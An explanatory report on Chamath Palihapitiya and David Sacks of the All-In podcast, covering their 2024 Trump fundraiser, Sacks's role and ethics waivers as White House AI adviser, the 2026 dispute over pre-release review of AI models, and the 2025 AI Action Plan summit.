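# Chamath Palihapitiya, the 2024 Trump campaign and the Trump administration's AI policy

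## Palihapitiya, the All-In podcast and the June 2024 fundraiser

Chamath Palihapitiya is a venture capitalist, a podcast host and a supporter of Donald Trump. He was born in Sri Lanka in 1976, grew up in Canada, studied electrical engineering at the University of Waterloo and moved to California in 2001. He led Facebook's growth work as it approached a billion users. He left in 2011 to found Social Capital, an investment firm that backed companies such as Slack and Box. Since 2018 the firm has mainly managed his own money, some of it invested in AI. Many small investors know him for his special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money on the stock market and then look for a business to merge with. The businesses he took public this way lost most of their market value in 2021 and 2022.

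Palihapitiya's link to the Trump administration runs largely through *All-In*, a weekly show on business, technology and politics that he hosts with three other technology investors, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. The show's own page, *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, describes the four as "industry veterans, degenerate gamblers & besties". Axios (2026) put the audience in the hundreds of thousands. Sacks, who made his name at PayPal and runs the firm Craft Ventures, later became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. When he and Palihapitiya raised money for Trump in June 2024, both were private citizens.

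### From Democratic donor to Republican host

Palihapitiya gave roughly $1.3 million to Democratic candidates and causes between about 2000 and 2019. His few other donations in that period included $7,500 to the Republican Ted Cruz in 2011. He gave more than $250,000 to Joe Biden in 2020, according to campaign records cited in *Trump heads to tech fundraiser in San Francisco* (2024), a CNBC report published by NBC Connecticut.

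Palihapitiya's break with the Democratic Party first showed in California. In January 2021 he announced that he would run for governor if voters recalled Gavin Newsom, a Democrat. California Insider reported that Sacks, a past donor to Newsom, supported Palihapitiya and described him as a centrist Democrat. Palihapitiya dropped the idea in February, but he had helped fund the recall. The Los Angeles Times' *These tech investors are spending big on either side of California recall* (2021) lists his contribution as $100,000. SomaliScan's *Palihapitiya, Chamath*, an unofficial copy of state and federal records, has two entries of $100,000, four days apart, to different recall committees.

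In 2023 Palihapitiya hosted a dinner at $50,000 a plate for Vivek Ramaswamy, a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, so the June 2024 fundraiser for Trump is hard to see as a sudden conversion. The Information objected at the time to a New York Times story that presented him as an investor turning against Biden, since he had made his leanings clear long before. He had still given money to Democrats, however. American Kahani's *Chamath Palihapitiya’s Fundraiser for Trump Signifies Growing Conservative Leanings of Silicon Valley* (2024) cites Politico's observation that his agreeing to host Trump was awkward for California Democrats who had taken his money in the same election cycle.

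Sacks's path to supporting Trump was less direct. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that he gave $50,000 to Mitt Romney in 2012 and $33,400 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, then sat out 2020. After the attack on the US Capitol, he said that Trump had "disqualified himself" from national office. In the 2024 cycle he backed Ron DeSantis and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. before Trump became the only candidate left with a serious chance of beating Biden. According to Fox News, Sacks signalled his support for Trump in March 2024, at a meeting in a Washington hotel with Donald Trump Jr. and JD Vance, then a senator for Ohio. He published his endorsement on X a couple of hours before the fundraiser, basing it on economic policy, foreign policy, the border and what he called legal fairness, not on AI or cryptocurrency.

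Palihapitiya did not answer questions from Reuters or CNBC. The fullest account of his reasons comes from that week's episode of *All-In*, as reported in *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in*, a Los Angeles Times article reprinted by Gulf Today. He described himself as "apolitical" and recalled his past donations to Democrats. He and Sacks both stressed that they had already held fundraisers for Kennedy and Ramaswamy. These remarks explain why a former Democratic donor might host a Republican, but they give little reason to support Trump in particular and do not mention technology policy. Sacks had a more definite aim for the fundraiser. On the podcast a week earlier, he had said that it might set off a "preference cascade", in which people who privately favoured Trump would find it acceptable to admit it.

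### The evening of 6 June

The idea for the event came from Vance, who had once worked in venture capital in San Francisco. "This all started with J.D. Vance calling," Sacks told the guests, according to a source quoted in the main Reuters report, *Trump rakes in $12 million at tech fundraiser in liberal San Francisco* (Ulmer, 2024). Palihapitiya hosted the event with Sacks and his wife Jacqueline at the couple's house in Pacific Heights. The invitation billed Sacks and Palihapitiya as "All-In co-hosts" (SFist, 2024). This put the podcast's name on the event, and its other co-hosts, Calacanis and Friedberg, drew criticism even though they were not hosting the fundraiser.

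The cheapest ticket cost $50,000 and covered the reception but not the dinner, according to 48 Hills' *Convicted felon who is running for president will be in SF*. Dinner cost $300,000 a person, including a photograph with Trump, or $500,000 a couple, which also included a place on the host committee. The event sold out. The Los Angeles Times counted about 80 guests, while The Western Journal's *San Francisco Tech Mogul Goes All-In for Trump, Hosts Fundraiser for Republican* (2024) reported about 100.

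The total of $12 million comes from people with an interest in the event's success. Harmeet Dhillon, California's Republican national committeewoman, gave it to reporters, and a second, unnamed source gave Reuters the same number. Sacks repeated it the next day on Fox Business, adding that the hosts had originally hoped for $5 million. According to *Trump in liberal San Francisco for high-dollar tech fundraiser* (Ulmer, 2024), a source was already predicting between $10 million and $15 million on the morning of the event. Federal filings list donors and dates but not the dinners that brought the money in, so the total cannot be checked against them. It is still plausible, because spread over 80 to 100 guests it averages $120,000 to $150,000 each, which fits a mixture of reception tickets and dinner places.

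Dhillon named the crypto investors Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss and executives of the exchange Coinbase among the guests. Vance and Doug Burgum, the governor of North Dakota, were there too. Both were on Trump's list of possible running mates. The Los Angeles Times also mentioned "some AI leaders" but did not name them.

### How a $300,000 ticket could be lawful

Besides hosting the dinner, Palihapitiya donated $300,000 on 31 May 2024, according to SomaliScan. This was the day after a New York jury convicted Trump and six days before the dinner. SomaliScan identifies the recipient only by the number C00867937. Trump 47 Committee's registration, *Statement of Organization* (2024), confirms that the number belongs to Trump 47 Committee, Inc. The donation equals the price of one place at the dinner, but nothing in the record ties it to a ticket.

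In 2024 an individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,300 for the primary and $3,300 for the general election. Trump 47 could accept far more because it was a joint fundraising committee. The FEC registration form defines this as a committee that collects donations for more than one political committee, pays the fundraising expenses and distributes the rest. The donor writes one cheque, and the committee splits it so that no recipient gets more than the donor could have given it directly.

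Trump 47 allocated each donation to its recipients in a fixed order. ABC 17 News' *PAC that pays Trump's legal bills gets priority over donations to RNC* describes an invitation from the spring of 2024 under which the first $6,600 went to the campaign, the next $5,000 to Save America, a political action committee that was paying Trump's legal bills, and up to $413,000 after that to the Republican National Committee (RNC). The RNC could receive that much because the law allowed an individual to give $41,300 a year to a national party's general account, plus $123,900 to each of three special accounts for its convention, headquarters and legal costs.

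Under that formula the tickets for 6 June would divide as follows, if the donors had given nothing earlier to the same recipients and each member of a couple paid half:

| Ticket | Trump campaign | Save America | RNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000, one person | $6,600 | $5,000 | $38,400 |
| $300,000, one person | $6,600 | $5,000 | $288,400 |
| $500,000, couple | $13,200 | $10,000 | $476,800 |

A later version of the formula, printed on the September invitation to Trump 47 Committee's *Women's Leadership Coalition Reception* (2024), divides a $300,000 cheque the same way. The RNC's first allotment was $289,100, so the donation would run out $700 before any money went to state parties. Filling every allotment would take $924,600. Donors could specify a different order, but one who followed the default and paid $300,000 to dine with Trump gave about 96 per cent of the money to the party and about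 2 per cent to his campaign.

The dinner raised a good sum, but it was not decisive for the committee. Trump 47 took in $118.5 million from April to June, according to the filing in ProPublica's *Trump 47 Committee, Inc. JUL QUARTERLY Filings* (2024). If all of the $12 million passed through the committee, the dinner supplied about a tenth of that total. It supplied less than 4 per cent of the $331 million that the campaign and the RNC together reported for the same quarter, a total given by Steinhauser (2024) in *Leading pro-Trump super PAC hauls in over $100 million past three months*. The fundraisers announced a far larger sum, nearly $53 million, for the 24 hours after Trump's conviction. Technology investors were not the only new donors. In *Trump's Latest Major Donors Revealed*, Shaw (2024) found from the committee's filing for the quarter that executives from both crypto and fossil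 fuels had given the maximum.

### What Trump said, and what the donors wanted

Trump spoke for about an hour. The accounts of what he said about cryptocurrency agree and are fairly specific. "He said he would be the crypto president," Trevor Traina, a technology executive and Trump's former ambassador to Austria, said in Reuters' *Trump pitches himself as 'crypto president' at San Francisco tech fundraiser* (2024). Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the data company Palantir, understood Trump to mean that Biden and Gary Gensler, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would have to stop their action against the industry within an hour of Trump taking office. Dhillon conceded that Trump gave no details of the policy.

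The talk about AI was lighter. Dhillon posted from the house that Trump was "cracking jokes about AI". Trump also talked about being a victim of deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings made with AI, and a young AI executive responded by explaining encrypted keys. In Heath's *Silicon Valley warms up to Donald Trump*, Ryan Selkis, who ran the crypto research company Messari, described what seems to be the same exchange. Someone in the audience proposed using a blockchain, the shared ledger on which cryptocurrencies run, to attach digital signatures to genuine media. Trump liked the idea and joked that it was better than the one he had heard from Elon Musk. Deepfakes are the only AI problem the group is known to have discussed, and the proposed solution used crypto technology. The guests who spoke to reporters recalled no promise about AI companies, chips or safety rules.

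The donors' grievances were mostly about matters other than AI. Crypto investors objected to Biden's veto, the week before, of a resolution that he said would limit what the SEC could do about digital assets. Traina thought the veto might have been "the final domino". Venture capitalists earn their returns when a start-up goes public or a larger company buys it, and both had slowed sharply, as Mathews (2024) explained in *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump*. The causes included rising interest rates and the Federal Trade Commission's challenges to large takeovers, and a new president could change the Commission's approach. Lower taxes and lighter regulation in general also drew technology money to the Republicans. AI companies stood to gain from much of this, since AI start-ups need buyers and investors like any others, but a wish for fewer rules on business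 is weak evidence of a worked-out position on AI. Selkis summed up Trump's own pitch as an attack on red tape and an offer to let innovation flourish.

The fundraiser's guests were also unrepresentative of the technology industry. According to figures released in May 2024, people working in communications and electronics, the category that includes technology companies, had given $18.1 million to Biden and groups supporting him, compared with $1.4 million for Trump. After Kamala Harris replaced Biden in July, Reed Hastings of Netflix said he was giving $7 million to a committee supporting her, and Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, endorsed her. A group called VCs for Kamala held an online fundraiser that as many as 600 people joined. According to Garfinkle (2024), in *The VCs for Kamala Zoom fundraiser highlights just how quickly this election*, it raised about $150,000, a third of it from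 the investor Ron Conway. LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman told that audience that Trump's backers in venture capital were worried about "little corner cases in crypto, taxation, or regulation". Hoffman disagreed with them about nearly everything, but his list of their concerns matches their own, and he did not mention AI either.

### Trump on the podcast

Two weeks after the dinner, Trump was a guest on *All-In*. The exchange that drew the most attention was about immigration, which matters to AI companies because they recruit heavily among foreign graduates of American universities. Calacanis asked Trump to promise that employers could bring in more of the world's most talented people. Trump promised, and added that foreign graduates of American colleges, including two-year colleges, should automatically receive a green card (permanent residence) with their diploma. His campaign soon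 limited the offer to the most skilled graduates, and only after strict vetting.

A year after the interview, Sacks said he had never expected to go into government until Trump came on the podcast (Fortune, 2025).

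## David Sacks as the White House adviser on AI

On 5 December 2024, a month after winning the election, Trump announced that Sacks would be his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a new post informally called czar. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024) quotes Trump's statement that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in both fields. Trump also chose him to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Sacks's specific task in crypto was to work on a legal framework for the industry, but the announcement included little about AI beyond the aim of American leadership.

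### A part-time post without legal authority

Sacks had less power than his title suggested. *Trump’s AI, Crypto Czar Faces ‘Tough Job’ to Promote Industries* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) notes that a White House adviser has no legal authority. Sacks therefore could not issue a regulation, grant an export licence or give orders to an agency. The post did not require Senate confirmation, according to McKenzie (2024), in *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’*. Sacks had to persuade Trump and other officials to act, and because they signed the resulting documents, his own part is hard to trace.

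Sacks did not want to leave Craft Ventures. He had said on *All-In* that a "key man" clause, which protects a fund's investors if a named partner stops working on it, would probably rule out a full-time government job. Fortune reported in December 2024 that the role "was created for him" and then shrank because he would neither sell his stake in Craft nor become a full-time official. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited that report in a May 2025 letter to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules. She also quoted a post on X in which Sacks said he wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

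Sacks was a special government employee, a category Congress created for temporary experts, who may work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365. This status allowed him to keep an outside job and its pay, and he did not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly. He took no government salary.

It is unclear whether Sacks stayed within the 130-day limit. Eight members of Congress asked him in a September 2025 letter from Senator Warren's office (2025), which calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said that he was splitting his weeks to stay under the limit, and the White House said that it counted only the days he did the czar's work. An even split would narrowly keep him under it, since half of a year's roughly 250 working days is 125. But that leaves little slack, because under the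 ethics office's guidance any day with more than trivial official work counts, including a day of calls from California.

Sacks continued his political fundraising after taking the post. According to press reports that Warren cited, he was to co-host a dinner on 5 May 2025, at $1.5 million a person, where the crypto industry would raise money for a political committee aligned with Trump.

### What the ethics waivers permitted

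The main federal conflict-of-interest law is a criminal statute that also covers special government employees. It bars officials from taking part in government matters that would affect their finances. An official with such an interest can stay out of the matter, sell the asset or obtain a written waiver. The official's agency may grant the waiver if the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the official's work. Sacks sold some assets and obtained waivers for others.

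Sacks and Craft first sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally, according to Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. They sold Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, as well as shares in Coinbase and the online broker Robinhood. The remaining holdings were mostly private stock that is hard to sell. The stake in BitGo, which stores crypto for clients, was about 2.5 per cent of Sacks's total assets, and the stake in Lightning Labs, a Bitcoin software company, was 1.1 per cent.

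A White House memo of 5 March 2025 allowed Sacks to keep these and still work on crypto policy. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* quotes the central sentence, in which the White House counsel, David Warrington, waives any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability" concerning digital assets. In ethics law that phrase means rules and policies for a whole industry, so the waiver did not cover a contract or case involving one named company.

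The memo acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but said they were too small a part of his wealth to matter, at under 3.8 per cent of his investment assets. Using a percentage, however, lets a richer official keep a bigger stake. If Sacks's investment assets were close to $2 billion, one estimate of his net worth, 3.8 per cent would be about $76 million.

Sacks later said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and concluded that he had no conflicts. The crypto memo supports a weaker claim, that the White House consulted the office but the decision lay "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House itself. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier. Warren asked whether the consultation came before or after the firing, and what the office had advised.

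The AI memo became public on 13 June 2025, almost five months after Sacks started work. It indicated that he was selling his interests in companies such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, Axios (2025) reported. He also sold his interest in Amazon, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. Sacks could keep Palantir because his waiver classed it as a software-as-a-service business rather than an AI company, although Palantir advertises "AI-Powered Automation for Every Decision", as SFGate's *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger* noted.

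### The New York Times investigation

On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". Five reporters spent five months on the article, examining Sacks's ethics filings and the investments he held directly or through Craft. They counted 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. Gizmodo reported that the filings described 438 holdings as software or hardware companies even though the companies marketed themselves as AI businesses. That group must overlap with the 449, since the two figures add up to more than 708.

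These numbers show how widely Sacks's interests were spread, not how much money was at stake. A tiny share of a start-up counts the same as a large holding, and by late 2025 almost any software investor would have held stakes in many companies that used AI. The Times acknowledged that it was difficult to say whether Sacks had profited from his government service, because the filings omit the value of his remaining stakes and the dates of the promised sales.

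The article also linked his policies to particular beneficiaries. It said his push for looser chip exports could bring chipmakers such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025), the Times also pointed to his part in a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates and his support for the GENIUS Act, a law on dollar-backed digital coins that stood to benefit one of his portfolio companies. The Times also argued that his White House role had raised the profile of *All-In*.

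Sacks replied that the Times had strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline, and had moved to a new allegation whenever he disproved one. His lawyers, the defamation firm Clare Locke, wrote that he had taken every step the ethics office found necessary and that the office had raised no concern about conflicts. They denied that he had worked for a time without an ethics letter on AI. They said he had given up any podcast revenue connected with AI or crypto companies. They also said a dinner with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had never happened, and the Times removed its reference to it. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said Sacks had dealt with potential conflicts before he started and that his insights were "an invaluable asset". The Times said it remained confident in its reporting.

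Sacks's most personal defence was that the job had cost him money, because he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of promising investments. That may well be true, and it makes a simple profit motive less likely, but the question about the stakes he kept remains.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the documents were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis, and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". The lawyers who took the other side, Warrington and Clare Locke, represented the White House and Sacks respectively. *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called on Sacks to resign. It described his temporary status as exempting him from anti-corruption laws. That is too strong, because the conflict-of-interest statute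 still covered him, which is why he needed waivers.

The best argument for the arrangement is that it gave the White House an adviser who understood the technology. In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025), Fortune's editor-in-chief accepted that Sacks and his friends would naturally benefit if he did the job well, but thought this "probably a small price to pay" for his expertise. She also wanted "radical transparency", which the filings did not provide.

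### What Sacks argued for in office

Sacks set out his position in his first public speech on AI as an official, at an Amazon conference in June 2025. According to Mintz (2025), a law firm's newsletter, he wanted light regulation, innovation led by private companies and more AI infrastructure in the United States. The newsletter also described him as the lead architect of the coming AI Action Plan. Basu (2026) wrote in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that this programme rested on the premise that China, not catastrophic risk from AI itself, was the main threat.

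The clearest case of Sacks's influence is the December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. NPR called him its architect and reported that he had helped write it. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that the administration considered "onerous" to the industry. States had passed more than 100 laws on AI, most of which dealt with deepfakes or required companies to disclose how their models work. Sacks had argued for the idea several times before, and the White House had shelved it. His persistence evidently mattered, but OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for the measure for months.

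Sacks's aims on chip exports are easy to document, but his effect is harder to establish. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) describes how he urged senators in September 2025 to remove new limits on chip exports from the annual defence bill. Bose wrote for Reuters that he "presided over a loosening" of Biden-era restrictions on AI chips for China. That wording does not establish who made the decision, and an adviser cannot grant export licences. Nvidia also had strong reasons to press for the same change.

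Some of Sacks's strongest opponents were on Trump's own side. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, lobbied against Sacks's policies at Mar-a-Lago and wanted AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence until people understood the risks better. He told NPR that he objected to Sacks's "judgment", not his conflicts of interest. That criticism would apply equally to an adviser with no investments, and poor judgment would explain Sacks's policies without assuming that he acted out of self-interest. Sacks had long believed that technology companies need room to grow, and he had invested accordingly.

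### From the White House to the science council

Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down because he had used up his time as a special government employee. He became co-chair of the president's science council, a role he said would let him make recommendations on other technologies as well as AI. He also planned to keep promoting the AI policy framework that Trump had published the week before.

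Two of the four *All-In* hosts, Sacks and Friedberg, now formally advise the president on science as members of the council. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, are also members. The council can only make recommendations, and Sacks's direct access to Trump probably gives him more influence than his membership does. In September 2026, Basu described Sacks as a powerful outside adviser who was still shaping AI policy.

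Leaving also freed him to disagree in public. In June 2026, while Trump was considering whether the government should own stakes in AI companies, Sacks called Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for such stakes a "stupidity tax", according to a headline in Fortune. Basu reported that Sacks had also "blessed" an operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda in the 2026 midterm elections and punish candidates who favoured tougher regulation. His endorsement does not mean that he paid for the operation or ran it.

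His financial interests also changed in 2026, when Craft gave up its stake in BitGo, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of him. The profile still listed Craft's investments in the defence company Anduril and in Replit, which makes AI coding tools.

### The dispute over reviewing AI models before release

Two months after Sacks stepped down, the administration came close to adopting a policy he opposed. Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026, so alarmed the White House that it considered having the government examine the most capable models before their public release. One version of the plan allowed 90 days for this. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in this field and could let Chinese companies catch up.

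Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI safety on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony hours before it was to start. The White House had invited the heads of the largest technology companies, and some were already travelling. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* attributed the decision to phone calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks. Trump said he disliked the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the callers succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff. OpenAI, however, supported the order.

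Trump signed an order on 2 June without a ceremony. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August under which companies could submit their most advanced models to the government before release, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The government would have up to 30 days to check a model for national security risks. Mitchell (2026) emphasised in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order ruled out mandatory licensing. The order also provided for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and told prosecutors to prioritise computer crimes committed with AI.

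How much the objectors gained depends on what the May draft contained, and the accounts conflict. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the abandoned plan as 90 days of mandatory testing, but Semafor had reported that the May order would not create a licensing regime. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two drafts "nearly identical", while an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said that it was not immediately clear how far they differed. The calls very probably delayed the order by 12 days, but there is only weak evidence that the objectors turned a mandatory review into a voluntary one. The cut from 90 days to 30 fits what Sacks and the companies had asked for, although it may have happened before 21 May.

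It is even harder to separate Sacks's contribution from those of Musk and Zuckerberg, who run companies that the policy would have affected directly. The episode does show that he could reach Trump on a pending decision after giving up the czar's post. But he did not get everything he wanted. The signed order closely resembled the Biden-era review that Trump had abolished on his first day back in office, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) observed, except that Biden's had been mandatory.

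Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further than the order when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that these steps amounted to licensing in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

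The withdrawals could have reflected a quarrel with one company more than a new policy. A Fortune headline at the end of June traced Anthropic's clashes with the government to "a decision not to play by the new rules of Trump's Washington". But a quarrel with Anthropic would not explain the request to OpenAI, which had supported the May order. Either way, the administration was controlling the release of AI models in the same month that it promised a voluntary system. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's argument for few barriers. How the voluntary system works is not public, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

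## The July 2025 summit and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six months after Sacks became czar. It launched the plan at "Winning the AI Race", a half-day summit in Washington that *All-In* co-hosted with the Hill and Valley Forum, a group linking US legislators and technology investors. Trump gave the main speech and signed three AI executive orders on stage.

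### Who hosted the summit, and who paid

*All-In* was originally going to host the summit alone. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), the podcast asked potential sponsors to pay $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events at a summit "bringing together President Donald Trump and leading A.I. innovators". The reporters had seen the written proposal. Two people with knowledge of the matter told them that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, called for a second host because she did not want the administration to appear to endorse the *All-In* brand. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that he then went to the organisers of Hill and Valley.

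All-In's branding still appeared with the president after the summit added another host. A photograph in Axios' *Trump on AI* (2025) shows Trump at a podium with the presidential seal, in front of a backdrop that reads "The Hill & Valley Forum" and "ALL-IN".

Visa and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sponsored the event, and the organisers would not disclose what the sponsors paid. The fullest reply to the Times is a four-page letter from Sacks's lawyers, Clare Locke, which he posted on X the day the article appeared. *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* quotes the letter's passage on the summit. The lawyers described the event as not-for-profit and said the podcast "lost money" on it. They wrote that the two sponsors helped cover the cost and received "nothing but logo placements", that "no access to President Trump was ever offered", and that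 no VIP reception took place.

Much of this is compatible with the Times's account. The newspaper reported that a sales proposal offered a reception, but did not report that anyone attended one. The two sides disagree about access. The proposal, as quoted, offered entry to events at a summit where Trump would appear. A sponsor might have hoped to meet him there, but the wording did not promise it. Nobody has published accounts for the event, so the only source for the claimed loss is Sacks's representatives. The event could also have lost money and still brought publicity. The Times estimated that ticket sales for the podcast's annual conference rose from $15 million in 2024 to about $21 million in 2025, although it could not show how much of the growth came from Sacks's government job.

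The NYSE got a little more from its sponsorship than a logo. Its media team covered the summit, and NYSE's *Winning the AI Race* features seven executives who were there. Trump also used his speech to praise Jeffrey Sprecher, who runs the exchange's parent company. But Trump called Sprecher a longtime friend, and Sprecher is married to Kelly Loeffler, the head of the Small Business Administration, so he had little need for a sponsorship to get the president's attention.

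### The day on stage

The hosts put the programme together in about ten days, though Palihapitiya seems to have done little of the work. In All-In Podcast's *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, Calacanis said that he and Palihapitiya "just parachuted in" and credited Friedberg with securing the speakers. Friedberg said the hosts had turned away many technology executives who wanted to speak. He openly said the message was that AI creates jobs and that the press was wrong to say it destroys them.

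Goldman (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* that several hundred people watched the hosts and guests, who sat in white chairs in front of American flags. The early speakers included Loeffler; Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; and executives from Palantir, the manufacturer Hadrian and Gecko Robotics. Vice President Vance, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD also appeared, as did the secretaries of the Treasury, commerce, energy and the interior.

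The organisers' announcement, printed in Whom You Know's *President Donald J. Trump to Deliver Keynote Address* (2025), named all four *All-In* hosts as moderators but did not assign them to particular sessions. In the opening discussion, recorded in All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race*, Calacanis asked Palihapitiya about the administration's ability to bring together people with different opinions. Palihapitiya replied that the country that masters a leading technology collects most of the economic gains and can then debate how to share them. He added that wealth on that scale also brings military dominance. He thought that mistrust of technology had let foreign competitors emerge, and he praised the previous six months as "a massive pivot back into this idea that America is the best".

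According to the speaker labels in an automatic transcript, Palihapitiya also asked Kratsios whether the government would open the valuable data held by the Department of Energy and the Food and Drug Administration to everyone or license it. Kratsios said the government generally preferred openness, but that much of the data was too messy to use. He pointed to $150 million in that summer's budget law for the Energy Department to work on the problem. The question cannot have shaped the Action Plan, which was already finished and had its own proposals for opening up federal data.

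Calacanis argued with Vance about skilled immigration and with the energy secretary, Chris Wright, about solar power and coal. Sacks told Calacanis on the next episode that people at the summit had found him rude, although Wright's chief of staff said the secretary had enjoyed their exchange.

Trump began speaking at 5:21 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025). He thanked Sacks for organising the summit and called the podcast "very good". He recalled thinking the show was "pretty new, pretty raw" when he appeared on it in 2024, and said that everybody he knew had seen the episode. He also thanked "Chamath and his wonderful wife, Nat" for coming.

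Trump promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI. He disliked the word "artificial" and wanted a new name for the technology. In Rev's transcript of the speech, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he also argues that AI companies cannot be expected to pay for every book or article their models learn from, though the Action Plan itself contains no proposal on copyright. Trump acknowledged that AI brought "peril as well as progress", and saw this as a reason for America to develop it first.

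A week later, Palihapitiya said on *All-In* that the speech, the orders and the new budget law gave "those of us that are in these markets a ton of runway". He expected an electricity shortage to make the federal government eager to do deals with energy companies. He said he had come away "really, really risk on", meaning ready to make bolder investments.

### Who wrote the plan, and what it can do

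Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was serving as both secretary of state and national security adviser, signed the plan's introduction. Accounts of the drafting differ in emphasis. Goldman credited Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in Kratsios's office, as the main staff drafter. None of these accounts mentions Palihapitiya having a role.

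Trump had commissioned the plan in January 2025, the same week he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Kratsios's office then asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 responses, including from technology companies and Hollywood actors.

The 28-page plan recommends more than 90 actions for federal agencies. It has no legal force of its own. Kratsios said he had wanted measures that the government could complete in six to nine months. The first of the plan's three pillars, innovation, covers deregulation, open models, research and the government's own use of AI. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, chip factories, the power grid and cybersecurity. The third, international diplomacy and security, covers the export of American AI and the controls meant to keep it from rivals. When Sacks introduced this pillar on stage, he spoke only of building the largest "ecosystem"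 and did not mention the controls.

The three executive orders put parts of the plan into effect immediately. One speeds up federal permits for large AI infrastructure projects, and another directs the Commerce and State departments to expand exports of American AI, from chips to software. The third restricts which AI models the government may buy.

### The main provisions

The plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives several reasons to support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, companies can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and scientists can study how they work. The drafters also wanted American open models to become a global standard. The proposed measures are mild, and developers would still decide whether to release their models. Agencies would help create a financial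 market in computing power, so that small users need not sign long contracts, and would encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. Biden's order had barely addressed open models, except to include the largest in its testing rules, though a later report from his Commerce Department was much more favourable to them, as Interconnects noted. Palihapitiya began advocating for open models in 2026.

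The energy proposals are more forceful. Agencies would exempt many data centre projects from full environmental review, make federal land available for data centres and their power plants, and consider a single nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. The plan opposes closing existing power stations early and favours sources that can run on demand. It names advanced geothermal energy, nuclear fission and fusion as new sources, and does not mention wind or solar.

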